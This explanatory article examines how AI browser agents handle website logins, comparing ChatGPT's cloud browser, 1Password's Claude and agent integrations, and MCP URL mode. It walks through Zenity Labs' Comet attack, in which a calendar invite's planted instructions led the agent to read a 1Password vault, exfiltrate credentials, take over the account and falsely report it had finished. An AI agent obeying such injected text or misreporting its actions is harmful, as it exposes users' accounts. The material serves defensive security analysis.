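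The Model Context Protocol (2025), a published standard for connecting AI applications to outside services, avoids this uncertainty by sending the user to a page in her own browser. A service's server can request information from her through a feature called elicitation. In form mode, the client, the application she is using, displays the questions and returns her answers. The version of 25 November 2025 forbids servers to request passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials this way. They must use URL mode, in which the client directs her to a web address and she enters the secret on that page. Barbettini and Dawson, who proposed URL mode, wanted such data to bypass the client entirely. Vercel, a web hosting company, describes the same division in the version of 28 July 2026. The Agent Client Protocol, a related standard, adapts the rules for opening the page. The client must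 show the full address, get the user's consent and keep the language model from inspecting the page or what she types. It should also highlight the domain and warn about suspicious addresses, including those in Punycode, an encoding that can hide look-alike letters. Because the page opens in her own browser, a password manager can apply its normal address check to any login it has saved. URL mode doesn't replace ChatGPT's form, because it delivers the secret to a service that needs it and doesn't sign a browser agent in to a website.

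### The password and the session on OpenAI's computer

Even when the user picks the right site, her password passes through a computer she doesn't control. The remote browser needs the actual characters to submit the shop's login form, so OpenAI's computer receives them even though the model doesn't see them. OpenAI says it does not store the username or password or use them to train its models. A user can't verify this, and someone who had broken into that computer while she was logging in might be able to read the password even if OpenAI never stored it.

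To let a cloud browser work in her account, she has to trust OpenAI's computer with the session. Trusting it with the password too adds risk, because a password usually lasts longer than a session and may open other accounts. The added risk is small if she uses that password only for the lens shop.

The session is the larger concern, as Notebookcheck argued in August. The session cookie is stored on a computer that the user cannot see and that keeps working after she shuts her laptop. OpenAI presents this as a convenience, since she stays logged in for future tasks until the session expires. But it also lets an agent return to the account while she is away, which it couldn't do if she had to sign in each time.

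How long the login lasts depends largely on the website. OpenAI said in 2025 that cookies in ChatGPT agent's browser persisted according to each site's policy. A bank may end a session after a few idle minutes, while a shop may keep a customer signed in for weeks.

The session also isn't tied to the device on which the user typed the password. After Voorhees signed in to two sites on his iPhone, he could use both through ChatGPT on his Mac. This is convenient, but it suggests that someone who got into her ChatGPT account could have the agent use her other accounts without knowing their passwords. She has good reason to protect her ChatGPT login at least as well as the logins she uses with the agent. Since 25 September 2026, ChatGPT on the web has had a security history where she can look for sign-ins she doesn't recognise.

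Staying logged in also increases the harm a prompt injection attack can do, as OpenAI warned when it launched ChatGPT agent. Three months later its security chief, Dane Stuckey, still called prompt injection a "frontier, unsolved security problem", Fortune reported. The sign-in form does not protect the session after the shop has accepted the password, but by late 2026 OpenAI had other defences for that stage, including permissions for each site and confirmation before payments.

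To end a session, the user opens Settings, selects "Cloud browser", and then selects "Cookies" under "Browser data". She can clear the data for one site or for all of them. Clearing a site's data signs the agent out, so the next task that needs the account will require a new login. For an account she uses with the agent once a year, such as the one at the lens shop, it makes sense to clear its data as soon as the order is complete.

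The ordinary sign-out button in the user's own browser ends only the session there, so the agent stays signed in. Some sites also have an option to sign out on all devices, which cancels the sessions on the site's side. Notebookcheck told its readers that they could not sign the agent out from the website itself, which is true only of sites without this option. Signing out on all devices is the better choice for a user who suspects theft, because clearing the cloud browser's data deletes only the cookie stored there. A copy in a thief's browser could continue to work until the site ended the session.

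## 1Password for Claude and other agents: the password manager fills the form

A password manager checks the site's address, so the user doesn't have to recognise the right site herself. On 16 July 2026, 1Password and Anthropic released 1Password for Claude, which does the whole login on the user's own Mac. 1Password also fills forms for agents whose browsers run on other companies' computers, in which case the password goes to a machine the user doesn't control.

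Most of the public detail about the Mac version comes from 1Password's security notes, as they stood in August 2026. The notes describe the design but report no tests of it. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* matches them on the main points, but Anthropic helped build the integration, so this isn't independent confirmation.

### Pairing the two apps

The lens customer needs the 1Password desktop app and browser extension, and the Claude desktop app and Chrome extension. She starts by connecting the two desktop apps. Any program on the Mac could use the name Claude, so 1Password checks the app's code signature. A developer signs an app with a private key, which lets macOS verify the signature and detect any later change to the app. 1Password accepts the connection only if the signature is valid, the app is on 1Password's list of trusted partners, and the publisher is Anthropic's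 verified Apple developer team.

The customer then confirms the pairing and chooses which of her 1Password accounts it applies to. 1Password saves her choice. The pairing lets Claude request logins but doesn't release any.

Each run of the agent gets its own keys. (1Password calls a run an agent session, which is separate from the signed-in session on a website.) Claude's app gives the new run an identifier, 1Password creates keys for it, and every request must include proof that the sender holds those keys. Browser extensions can send each other messages, so a malicious one could pretend to be Claude's, but 1Password would reject its requests because they would lack this proof. The keys also keep Claude's own runs separate, so if the customer releases a login for her lens order, another run that is comparing hotels can't use it.

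### What one approval covers

At the shop's login page, Claude sends 1Password a request to sign in and may add a short reason. 1Password treats every part of the request as untrusted, which is sensible because a planted instruction may have influenced anything the agent writes. It uses the text only to search for matching logins and to display as plain text, so a request cannot contain a fake button or imitate a 1Password window.

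The approval window is part of 1Password's desktop app, not the web page. It shows which login Claude is requesting, with the matching one already selected. The customer can approve it, pick a different login, add others or refuse. If she and her husband have separate accounts at the shop, she can make sure Claude uses hers. She confirms with her fingerprint.

In its launch post, 1Password describes access as lasting for the current task. According to its security notes, each approval covers the selected logins for one run of the agent, and a new run needs a new approval. The extension keeps the logins ready during the run, so if the shop signed the customer out halfway through the order, Claude could apparently have the same login filled again without asking her. The extension deletes the logins when Claude signals that the task is complete, when the browser closes, or after nine hours,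 whichever comes first.

A lens order takes a few minutes, so the nine-hour limit matters mainly for a run that the user starts and then forgets. The limit is also a reason not to add extra logins to an approval, because the run can use each of them for up to nine hours.

Claude can still have access to an account after the user's approval expires. According to MacRumors' *1Password for Claude Lets AI Log In Without Seeing Your Passwords* (2026), access "ends when the task has been completed". This is true of the password but not of the account, because the site's session cookie stays in Chrome after 1Password has deleted its copy of the password. Claude's extension also works in the user's own browser, where they may already be signed in to the site. In that case there is no login to approve, and Claude can use the account without involving 1Password.

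### The fill

Once the customer approves, 1Password's desktop app sends the login to 1Password's browser extension. The two programs encrypt the messages with a protocol based on Noise, a published framework for secure channels, and each verifies the other's identity. A relay on the Mac carries the messages but cannot read or alter them. The extension holds the login in memory, encrypted with AES-256-GCM (a standard cipher that also detects tampering), and never writes it to disk. The password does not pass through 1Password's or Anthropic's servers on the way.

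The extension then compares the page's address with the addresses saved in the login. If they match, the fill goes ahead as follows:

1. Claude stops reading and tracking the page.
2. 1Password fills in the username and password, or a one-time code.
3. 1Password submits the form itself and verifies that the submission happened.
4. If the submission failed, 1Password clears every value it filled in.
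5. 1Password reports success or failure, and Claude starts reading again.

It is important that 1Password submits the form, because if Claude did, the real password would still be in the box when Claude looked at the page again. In the launch post, 1Password says it also checks after the fill whether the page has exposed any secrets. It does not explain how this check works or what happens if it finds an exposed secret.

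Claude can list the logins the user has approved, including their titles, usernames or email addresses, and saved websites. This puts the username in the model context, where it would probably end up anyway once Claude started working in the account. Claude needs some of this information to choose the right login, and 1Password likens it to the suggestions it normally shows in a web page. Otherwise, Claude receives only a success or failure result.

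1Password also records each release in the account's item usage history, where the customer can look if she later suspects that an agent used the wrong login.

### When the address doesn't match

The address check does the most to protect the user from her own mistakes. Suppose Claude follows an advertisement to a copy of the lens shop's website. 1Password suggests no login because none is saved for that address. The user is in a hurry, so she searches for the shop's login in the approval window and selects it herself, which 1Password allows. The fill should still fail, because the extension checks the page's address again before it enters anything in the form.

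Some of Malla and Siby's agents failed at this step. 1Password's check is a fixed rule in a program, so neither a persuasive page nor a hurried user can get an exception.

The user can still defeat the check by changing the saved address. In its set-up guide, 1Password advises a user who doesn't see the correct login suggested to check that the website saved in the item exactly matches the login page's address, and to edit the item if it doesn't. That is reasonable when a real shop has moved its login page to a new domain, but on a copy of the shop it would lead her to add the attacker's address to her own login, and the check would then pass. The missing suggestion is the best phishing warning she will get, so she should confirm the new address elsewhere, such as in an old order confirmation, before she edits anything.

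The check also compares addresses only, so it can't detect an attacker who has taken over a page on the real shop's site.

### Agentic Mode

Running a password manager in the same browser as an agent creates a danger. 1Password normally puts suggestions into login boxes for the user to click, and an agent can click them too. An attack on Perplexity's Comet browser reached an unlocked 1Password vault, which shows that attackers can use an agent to get into a password manager it was never meant to operate.

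1Password released Agentic Mode together with the Claude integration. When an agent takes control of a browser tab, this mode removes the extension's suggestions, notifications and offers to save passwords from the page. The agent can then use 1Password only by sending a request for the user to approve.

The mode switches on automatically, even for someone who has never connected 1Password to Claude. 1Password said at launch that it also supports other "compatible" agents, but did not name any. The mode may not cover users of other agents, because the extension can only lock down when it recognises that an agent is in control.

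The mode can also inconvenience the user. The security notes say that it applies only to the tab the agent controls, but 1Password's set-up guide warns that the user can't interact with the extension or use it to sign in to other websites until she closes Claude's group of tabs. Anthropic, however, tells users that they can open the extension at any time to check that the mode is active or to cancel the task. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and the behaviour may have changed between versions. A user who needs the extension for her own work while Claude orders her lenses may have to wait or cancel the order.

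### Cryptography and trust in software

This approach doesn't rely on the model to spot attacks. Even if an attacker controls everything Claude reads, he can't get the model to repeat the password, because the model never receives it. 1Password won't fill it in on his site, because the address doesn't match, and he can't collect the other logins in the vault, because the user would have to approve each one. LoginTrap's false prompts and Malla and Siby's fake Amazon page would both have failed the address check. The user also never has to type or remember a password, so she can have a long, random one for each site, and a password leaked from the lens shop won't open her email account.

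*1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords*, The Next Web's report on the launch, includes a similar opinion from Joe Supan, who covers password managers for CNET. He would normally be very wary of giving an AI agent access to his password manager, but he thought the product had several good safeguards, particularly the biometric check for each login.

Some of these protections are cryptographic, so nobody can get around them without the keys, but others are weaker because they hold only if a program does what its maker promised.

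| Protection | Basis | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Only Anthropic's app can pair as Claude | Cryptography | The app's signature, which macOS verifies |
| Each request comes from an enrolled run | Cryptography | Keys that 1Password creates for the run |
| Nothing between 1Password's two programs can read the login | Cryptography | The encrypted channel |
| Claude's app identifies its runs honestly | Software | Anthropic's app |
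| The login goes only to a saved address | Software | 1Password's extension |
| Claude doesn't read the page during the fill | Software | Anthropic's app and extension |
| No password stays on the page after a failed login | Software | 1Password's extension |
| The approval ends with the task | Software | A signal from Claude, with the nine-hour limit as a backstop |

The pause during the fill is the most delicate of these. 1Password encrypts the login on its way to the form, but the website needs the actual characters, so the login is unencrypted once it is in the form. 1Password then depends on Anthropic's software to stop reading the form during the fill.

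Still, having a program pause the screenshots is much better than relying on a model not to reveal a secret. If Anthropic built the pause into the program that takes Claude's screenshots, as 1Password's description suggests, a planted instruction can't cancel it. A bug could still cancel it, but developers can find and permanently fix a bug in a short piece of code.

1Password says it accepts the risk of trusting Claude's app. After pairing, 1Password relies on the app to identify each run accurately. An attacker who compromised the app could send their own requests, but the user would still have to approve each release in a window that names Claude. This protects well against unexpected requests, but less well when the user is already expecting one. The attacker could presumably also pass off a new task as part of an old run and use a login the user had already approved, but only to sign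 in to the genuine site.

1Password also accepts the risk of an attacker who already controls the Mac. It warns that someone who can run code with the user's permissions, even without being an administrator, can interfere with the protections. This includes ordinary malware, which no password manager can do much about. An agent that runs code on the user's machine may have the same permissions, so a user who allows that gives up some of the separation the product provides.

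1Password also accepts that any script on the destination page can read the password once it is in the form. Many online shops load scripts from other companies, for advertising or customer chat, and a malicious one could copy the login, just as it could if a person typed the password. 1Password submits the form immediately to give such a script less time.

### A genuine site and a bad reason

The address check doesn't help when an attacker wants the agent to log in to a genuine site. A review planted on the lens shop's site might tell Claude to sign in to the customer's email and look for a password reset code. Claude would then ask 1Password for the email login, perhaps giving the reason "to find your prescription". The email site's address matches, so only the customer can stop the login.

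She has a fair chance of noticing. The window shows which login Claude is requesting, and she asked for contact lenses, which have nothing to do with her email. But the stated reason sounds plausible, and someone who has approved twenty requests that week may not read the next one carefully. 1Password rightly treats the reason as untrusted, and she should too. The name of the login is better evidence because it comes from her vault. If she can't see why the task needs that account, she should refuse.

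The Next Web concluded in July that it "remains to be seen" whether the approach would withstand the prompt injection attacks that had already worked against AI browsers. Even without a public test, the design gives good reason to think such attacks won't steal the password. But doubt is justified about misuse of a login that the user has approved, because 1Password's protection ends when the site accepts the password.

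A user of any password manager also depends on the company that makes it. MacRumors reported on 25 November 2026 that 1Password had suffered a breach that month, after signs on 19 November that someone had broken into an employee's GitHub account. 1Password said the intruder obtained some customers' names and email addresses but no vault contents. This is far less serious than losing passwords, but a phisher could use the list to send customers believable emails that appear to come from 1Password and ask them to approve a request or change a saved address.

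### What the Mac version cannot do

The integration handles only logins and one-time codes. According to 1Password's set-up guide, the integration doesn't support passkeys, and sites with a "Sign in with Google" button may not work properly. At launch it didn't support payment cards or identity details either, although The Next Web reported that 1Password planned to add them. The lens shop has the customer's card on file, so she could still complete her order.

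The product is for Macs, and Anthropic describes it as a beta for its paid plans. In a company, administrators of both Claude and 1Password may have to permit it, because Anthropic leaves it off by default for Team and Enterprise plans and 1Password has a separate policy for business accounts.

Several users also reported in July that the connector was missing from Claude or would not connect, in replies to 1P_Blake (2026), *Give Claude access without giving up your credentials*, an announcement on 1Password's forum. One user paired the apps, but every request then failed because the relay between 1Password's app and extension was unavailable. Another reported a failed connection at the end of August, with newer versions and both company settings switched on. Forums attract people with problems, so we can't tell from these posts how common the failures were. None of the posts describes a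 leaked password, but the failures create an indirect risk because a user whose fill doesn't work may paste her password into the chat.

The limit on unattended work is harder to remove because the design requires a fingerprint before each new run can use a login. If the customer schedules Claude to reorder lenses at three in the morning and the shop has signed her out, Claude can't place the order until she wakes up and approves the login. She could avoid this by staying signed in to the shop, but she would then lose the chance to refuse Claude access at the fingerprint prompt.

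### Browserbase's cloud browser

1Password had built a cloud version nine months before the one for Claude. In *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser*, 1Password's chief technology officer, Wang (2025), announced a partnership on 8 October 2025 with Browserbase, which rents cloud browsers to developers who build agents. The product, Secure Agentic Autofill, places a copy of 1Password's extension in the remote browser. When an agent needs a login, the user gets a request on their own device. If they approve it, the device encrypts the login and sends it to the remote extension, which fills in the form.

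The password is encrypted from her device to the extension, so no server in between can read it. But the extension has to decrypt it to fill in the form, and it does this on a computer that Browserbase runs. Someone with full control of that computer could in principle take the password from its memory or from the page. On the Mac, 1Password lists an attacker with this kind of control as an accepted risk, but in a cloud browser, a company always has that control as part of its normal business. Wang writes that Browserbase can't see or change anything in the vault without the user's approval. This protects the user's other logins, but not the one just released.

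SiliconANGLE's *1Password tackles AI credential risks with new Secure Agentic Autofill integration* (2025) reported that Secure Agentic Autofill was at first available only in early access and only through Browserbase. In *Securing AI-driven browser workflows with Browserbase and 1Password*, 1P_Blake (2025) told customers that developers had to opt in and that the ordinary extension would not change.

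### 1Password for Agents

On 22 October 2026 1Password announced a wider platform, 1Password for Agents, for personal assistants from several companies. Logging in works much as it does with Claude. The agent proves its identity with a digital key, the user sees which login it requests and why, and 1Password fills in the form if she approves. 1Password says that it removes the login once the website has accepted it, so the agent can't read it or use it again.

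Press accounts differ on which agents could use the platform that day. Engadget's *1Password will let you hand your data security over* prematurely reported that 1Password "now works with" Meta's Muse, Anthropic's Claude Duet, OpenAI's ChatGPT Work and dots, SpaceXAI's Grok Bot and Town. According to 1Password's page, Muse and Grok Bot were "rolling out over the coming days", and users of other agents could join a waiting list. The page's introduction also named Claude, ChatGPT Work and dots as if they already worked with the platform, which may explain the confusion. Mynavi News' *1Password、AIにパスワードを渡さずログイン AIエージェント向け連携機能を発表* (2026) and Tamindir's *1Password ile Yapay Zeka Ajanları Şifreyi Görmeden Giriş Yapacak* (2026), both from the following day, list Claude Duet, ChatGPT Work, dots and Town's assistant, Townie, as coming soon.

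| Agent or service | Who runs the browser that receives the password | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Browserbase | Browserbase | Early access from 8 October 2025 |
| Claude on a Mac | The user | Available from 16 July 2026, in beta |
| Muse | 1Password's page does not specify | Due within days on 22 October 2026 |
| Grok Bot | Probably its provider, since it works while the user's computer is off | Due within days on 22 October 2026 |
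| Claude Duet, ChatGPT Work, Townie | OpenAI for ChatGPT Work; 1Password's page does not specify for the others | "Soon" on 23 October 2026 |
| ChatGPT's dots | OpenAI | "Soon" on 23 October; OpenAI announced it on 2 December 2026 |

Engadget also reported that usernames stay hidden from all of these agents. That would be stricter than the Mac version, in which Claude can see the username of a login the user has approved. On its page, 1Password promises only that agents don't see the password or one-time code, so it is safer to assume that an agent may learn the username.

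The platform's rules may also require approval less often. 1Password warns that the frequency of approval requests can vary between agents, so someone used to a new prompt for each run of Claude can't count on the same from Muse or Grok Bot. It's worth finding out how long an approval lasts before connecting an agent.

1Password included the platform in its Individual and Families plans at no extra cost. According to Mynavi News, it did not yet work for accounts on 1Password's European and Canadian sites, 1Password.eu and 1Password.ca.

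### ChatGPT's dots

OpenAI's dots work in the cloud browser, where the user had to type her login into ChatGPT's form until the end of November. OpenAI's help page of 28 November and its release notes for October and November don't mention 1Password. On 2 December, OpenAI announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that a dot can now, with the user's approval, fill in a login from her personal 1Password vault or from ChatGPT's own Password Manager.

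Xcelcor, citing OpenAI's help pages, reports that the user picks the login in 1Password, checks the website's address there and approves. OpenAI states that the AI model does not see the password. The password still has to reach OpenAI's computer, as it does when the user types it into the form.

The new method is a clear improvement on the form if 1Password applies its usual address check. 1Password shows the address, which suggests that it receives the real site's address and not ChatGPT's. But OpenAI tells the user to check the address, so it is unclear whether 1Password would refuse a mismatch or simply display it. On the Mac, 1Password's extension is in the same browser as the login page and can read the address directly. If dots work without a copy of the extension in the cloud browser, 1Password has to rely on the address that OpenAI's software sends it, and a bug in that software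 could make a false shop look genuine to both 1Password and the user. Until one of the companies explains how this works, she should read the address each time.

With ChatGPT's Password Manager, OpenAI both stores the passwords and runs the agent. 1Password keeps the passwords with a separate company, so a break-in at OpenAI would not by itself open the vault. Xcelcor found no help page for ChatGPT's password manager on 3 December and couldn't tell its readers how to remove a saved login, which is a good reason to wait before putting anything important in it.

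According to Xcelcor, which quotes OpenAI's release notes, logins can also come from a third source, the password manager on an iPhone or Android phone. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention this source, and its help pages gave no instructions for it. OpenAI also had not published a list of the websites where dots can sign in.

Dots can at least partly solve the problem of unattended work. The user approves a login once, and the dot stays signed in until the site ends the session. If she approves the lens shop's login on Monday, the dot may be able to place an order on Thursday night while she is asleep, without using 1Password again. Disconnecting 1Password in ChatGPT's settings stops new fills, but to sign the dot out of the shop, she also has to clear the cloud browser's cookies.

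## Perplexity's Comet and the unlocked 1Password vault

A password manager's approval window and address check protect a login only if the agent has to go through them. Months before 1Password released its integration with Claude, some people were using its ordinary browser extension in Comet, the AI search company Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent. 1Password (2025) had announced a partnership with Perplexity on 17 September 2025 and told customers that its usual end-to-end encryption would protect their data in Comet.

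Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security products for AI agents, then tested Comet with 1Password. Its *PerplexedBrowser*, published in March 2026, describes how an attacker could use Comet's agent to read a stored password and, in a second demonstration, take over the whole 1Password account.

### What the agent did

The attack began with instructions planted in a calendar invitation. The user asked Comet to handle the meeting while her 1Password extension was unlocked.

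Comet followed the planted instructions and opened 1Password's website, where customers can view and edit their vaults in the browser. The extension signed it in automatically. The agent searched for a stored login, opened it and revealed the password, which put it in the model's context. It then sent the username and password to the attacker's server inside a web address, returned to the calendar and reported that it had finished. All this happened in the background while the user looked at her calendar.

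In the second demonstration, the agent went to the account settings and changed the password for 1Password itself. This required the current password, which the extension filled in. The agent then collected the user's email address and Secret Key, a code that 1Password generates on the customer's device and cannot recover for them. With these and the new account password, the attacker had everything required to sign in on a new device and open the whole vault, including notes, API keys and recovery codes for other services.

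Zenity Labs calls this a zero-click attack because the user doesn't have to click or approve anything after her first request. She does still have to ask Comet to handle the invitation while the extension is unlocked. The researchers recorded the attack working on video but give no success rate over repeated runs.

### The missing boundaries

The first failure was that Comet's agent treated the attacker's instructions as part of the user's request. Models still make this mistake, so it is more useful to ask why one mistake was enough to expose a password vault.

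One reason was automatic sign-in, which 1Password had added as a convenience. The company estimated that it saved customers a combined total of about two days of typing a week. When someone opens the vault's website, the sign-in page requests the details it needs from the extension, which supplies them if the page is at an approved 1Password address. The extension doesn't check whether the user or an agent opened the page. This hardly matters in an ordinary browser, because the user opens the pages herself.

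1Password later shortened the list of approved addresses in version 8.12.21 of the extension, after another researcher pointed out that the list included pages with content from outside marketing platforms. The change fixed a different weakness and would not have stopped Comet, which used the genuine sign-in page.

The second reason was that the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default in the configuration Zenity Labs tested. If a user unlocked it at nine in the morning to check her bank balance, the vault would still be available when she asked Comet about a meeting after lunch. A shorter unlock period reduces the risk only partly. If she relies on the extension to log the agent in to websites, she has to keep it unlocked while the agent is working, which is when an attack can happen.

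The third reason was that the agent could use every page the user could. Comet did not distinguish the vault's website from any other. The Secret Key protects well against someone who steals a password and tries it on another computer, but it does not protect the vault inside a browser that is already signed in.

1Password's usual safeguards did not prevent either demonstrated attack. *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension* (Hall and Sen, 2026) lists several that still applied: the extension fills a login only at a matching address, it gives access to one item at a time, and nobody can use it while it is locked. In the first demonstration, the agent read the login directly in the vault, so the address check didn't apply. In the second, the extension filled the account password into 1Password's own website, where the address was correct.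 The one-item limit slows a thief only until he takes over the account.

### Two findings with different dates

Zenity Labs published the vault finding together with a related one, in which Comet's agent opened files on the user's computer and sent their contents to an attacker. Both attacks began with a calendar invitation, and the companies handled them over the same winter, so their fixes are easy to confuse.

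| Date | Vault finding | File-access finding |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2025 | | Zenity Labs reports it to Perplexity |
| 3 November 2025 | Zenity Labs reports it to Perplexity and 1Password | |
| 24 November 2025 | 1Password concludes that its product has no vulnerability | |
| 4 December 2025 | Perplexity acknowledges the finding | Perplexity acknowledges the finding |
| 23 January 2026 | | Perplexity issues a fix |
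| 27 January 2026 | | Zenity Labs reports a way around the fix |
| 30 January 2026 | 1Password publishes its advisory | |
| 11 February 2026 | | Perplexity issues a second patch |
| 13 February 2026 | Perplexity introduces its measures | Zenity Labs confirms that the patch works |

According to Zenity Labs' account of the file-access finding, the two patches from January and February stop the agent from opening any local files. The block applies to every user, whatever the model has read. Perplexity did not put a similar block on password vaults.

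The press release of 3 March blurs this difference. In it, Zenity (2026) announced that Perplexity had addressed the underlying problem in the browser before publication, which could lead a reader to think that the vault attack no longer worked. But Zenity's own researchers warned that users who had not changed their settings were still exposed. The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* reported that the block on local files was on by default, while users had to set up the main vault protections themselves.

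### What each remedy stops

The remedies differ in whether they prevent the agent from reading a stored login, prevent the account takeover, or do both.

| Remedy | Reading a stored login | Taking over the account | Default in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automatic sign-in to the vault's website | Stops it, unless the agent gets in another way | Stops it, unless the agent gets in another way | Automatic sign-in was on |
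| Confirmation before filling a login | Does not stop it if automatic sign-in is on | Stops the demonstrated method if the user refuses | Off |
| Vault's website blocked in Comet | Stops it | Stops it | Off |
| Second factor for the 1Password account | Does not stop it | Stops it | The user has to set it up |
| Single sign-on through an employer | Does not stop it | Stops it | Depends on the employer |
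| Better attack detection and stricter confirmation in Comet | Makes it less likely | Makes it less likely | Built in |

According to Zenity Labs, the attack would have been impossible if the user had turned off automatic sign-in and turned on confirmation before filling. The two settings work best together because, even with automatic sign-in off, the agent reaches a sign-in page where the extension might fill in the account password if the user has saved it in her vault. The confirmation prompt, which appears in a window the agent cannot see, lets her refuse. Neither setting ends a session that is already open, so she should also sign out of the vault's website after using it.

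Zenity Labs lists the confirmation prompt among the measures 1Password introduced in response, but 1Password (2025) had already mentioned it in an August advisory about another autofill problem, before the partnership with Perplexity. The option to turn off automatic sign-in was new, and companies could also decide whether their staff could use the feature.

Blocking the vault's website in Comet is the strongest single remedy. The agent then cannot work on that site, whatever instructions it has read, and Zenity Labs says this would have prevented the entire attack. The user has to enter the address herself, and if her account is on 1Password.eu or 1Password.ca, she needs to block that address as well as 1Password.com. The block protects only the sites on her list, so Comet could still misuse her email if she hadn't added it.

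A second factor stops the account takeover because the attacker has to sign in from his own computer, which requires a code he doesn't have. It doesn't stop the agent from reading the vault in the user's browser, which has already passed that check. A customer on 1Password's forum, mtoboll, described entering an email address, Secret Key, password and two-factor code once and then signing out. On the next visit, the unlocked extension signed in automatically. A 1Password moderator had explained that the feature was meant to work this way.

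The second factor should be somewhere other than the vault, such as an authenticator app on a phone. If the vault also generates the code, an agent that can read the vault may be able to read the code too. Even when the second factor keeps the attacker out, the agent may already have changed the account password, so the user's own password might no longer work.

Single sign-on has a similar effect for people who use 1Password at work. They sign in through their employer's login system. Zenity Labs says they cannot reset their own password without an administrator's approval. The agent can't reset it either, but it can still read whatever is in the unlocked vault.

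Perplexity also trained its defences on this attack and made the agent stricter about asking users before sensitive actions. Zenity Labs welcomes both changes but doesn't rely on either, since new attacks may get past the trained defences and users may tire of the confirmation prompts.

### Whether the defaults have changed

In March 2026, automatic sign-in and the long unlock period were still the defaults in 1Password. The company turned off automatic sign-in in July, with little publicity. On 27 July, hegguardo (2026) asked on 1Password's forum, in *'Unlock 1Password.com using the extension' function missing*, why the feature had stopped working and its setting had disappeared. An employee replied the next day that 1Password had temporarily disabled it and that customers would have to unlock the website manually. The support team had told hegguardo that the company was adding safeguards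 and hoped to bring the feature back.

This is better than an off switch because it also protects people who have never heard of the attack. In Zenity Labs' first demonstration, the agent would have reached the sign-in page and needed the account password. But if the user had saved that password in her vault, the confirmation prompt would still matter.

The release notes for the next version suggest how 1Password might restore the feature more safely. On 29 July, 1P_SimonH (2026) announced in *1Password in the browser 8.12.32-26* that the extension now prevents automatic sign-in to the vault's website during an Agentic Mode session. If automatic sign-in returns, customers could use it themselves, but an agent that 1Password recognises could not.

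The same version blocks pasting the Secret Key into a website. That could help someone tricked by a phishing page into entering the key. It probably would not have stopped Comet, which sent the key in a web address and, as far as the published account shows, never pasted it into a form.

Automatic sign-in was probably still disabled in late November. Brandon's *1Password in the browser beta* lists changes up to version 8.12.48, and its entries after July don't mention the return of automatic sign-in or a shorter default unlock period. Users should therefore check the unlock period themselves. It is unclear whether Comet now blocks password managers by default. Until Perplexity confirms this, a Comet user should block her vault's address manually.

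### Whether the vault was at fault

1Password says this was not a flaw in its vault. Hall and Sen call it an "ecosystem-level risk" that arises when an agent reads untrusted content while holding the user's permissions. They point out that the attack did not break the encryption or bypass any security control, and that the agent did only what a signed-in user could do. They don't name Comet or blame a particular company, but Zenity reported in a press release that 1Password had confirmed the root cause lay in how Perplexity's browser runs its agent.

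Perplexity's position is known mainly through Zenity Labs, which says the company acknowledged the vulnerability, responded quickly and worked with the researchers on measures to address it. Zenity largely agrees with 1Password that the problem is wider than one product. Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury said, "This is not a bug", and described the problem as an inherent vulnerability in systems that act for a user.

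They are right about the encryption. It protects a vault from people who don't have the keys, but the user had unlocked this one herself. Another password manager would have been exposed in the same way if an agent could open its website and read the contents without another check. 1Password's assurance in September 2025 about end-to-end encryption in Comet was therefore true but did not address the main danger.

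1Password still had something to fix. Automatic sign-in was its own feature, and the company had promoted its extension for a browser that it knew contained an agent. A design that was reasonable when only the user could open the vault's website became risky when an agent could open it too. 1Password seems to have accepted this in practice by disabling the feature. Perplexity bears at least as much responsibility, because it had no fixed rule to stop an agent that reads strangers' messages from working inside a password vault.

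Hall and Sen write that 1Password wants boundaries that don't rely on an AI system interpreting rules correctly. That is the right aim, and the address check meets it. But the check controlled only where the extension filled in a password, and the agent had another way to get one.

### Requesting a fill and operating the manager

The case shows why it matters whether an agent can operate the password manager itself or only request a fill. An agent reordering contact lenses needs one login at one web address. If it can only request a fill, as with Claude on a Mac, it can use only a login the user has approved and never sees the password.

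An agent that can operate the password manager can use the same search box, "reveal" button and account settings as the owner. It can look up her bank password during an unrelated task. The address check doesn't prevent this, because the vault's website is genuine and the agent can read a password there without using autofill. There may be no approval window either. Comet's user had asked for help with a meeting, and the agent never had to request a login from her.

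A company can therefore truthfully promise that the model never sees a password when it is filled in, even though the same agent can open the vault and read it. Before relying on such a promise, a user should check whether the agent can reach the password manager by any other route, including its website and the extension's own buttons. 1Password later addressed those two routes with Agentic Mode, but only for agents the extension recognises. The Bitwarden connector has the same problem by design.

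If Agentic Mode doesn't cover her agent, a user can get much of the same separation by keeping the extension in her everyday browser and running the agent in another one, where she has never signed in to the vault. She has to type any password the agent's browser needs. For a lens order once or twice a year, the extra typing is worth it to keep every other password out of the agent's reach.

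## Desktop applications and agents that run code

Keeping the password manager in a separate browser from the agent works only while the agent stays in its own browser. Some agents now operate across the whole desktop and sometimes run commands. Two protections that work well in a browser are weaker on the desktop.

The address check relies on the browser to report a page's true address, but a native application (a program installed on the computer) has no web address. If the owner of the lens shop keeps her stock records in a native application with its own login window, her password manager has to recognise the program by its name or some other detail, which a malicious program may be able to copy.

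A browser agent can't reach the separate approval window, but a desktop agent works on the same screen as that window and may be able to read it and click in it. 1Password's Agentic Mode doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to the browser tab the agent controls. A fingerprint check still helps, since the agent can't provide a fingerprint.

### How password managers recognise a program

*Vault Raider*, which Infantino, Ali and colleagues presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2026, examined what password managers do when there is no web address. The researchers tested 1Password, Keeper, LastPass, KeePassXC and MacPass on macOS, Windows and Linux, wherever the product could fill logins in native applications.

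Infantino and colleagues assumed that the user has installed a malicious program that looks harmless and that her password manager is running. They kept the vaults unlocked in their tests. On a Mac, they also assumed that the program has Accessibility permission, which lets one program operate others. They consider this realistic because about 20% of the 100 most popular free apps in Apple's Mac store request it. On Windows, the program needed no special permission.

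The products recognised programs in quite different ways:

| Password manager | macOS | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| 1Password | The program's identifier, code signature and developer, but only in the main autofill | No check |
| Keeper | The program's display name | The window's title |
| LastPass | Not available | The window's title |
| KeePassXC | The program's display name, and the user confirms | The window's title, and the user confirms by default |
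| MacPass | The window's title | Not available |

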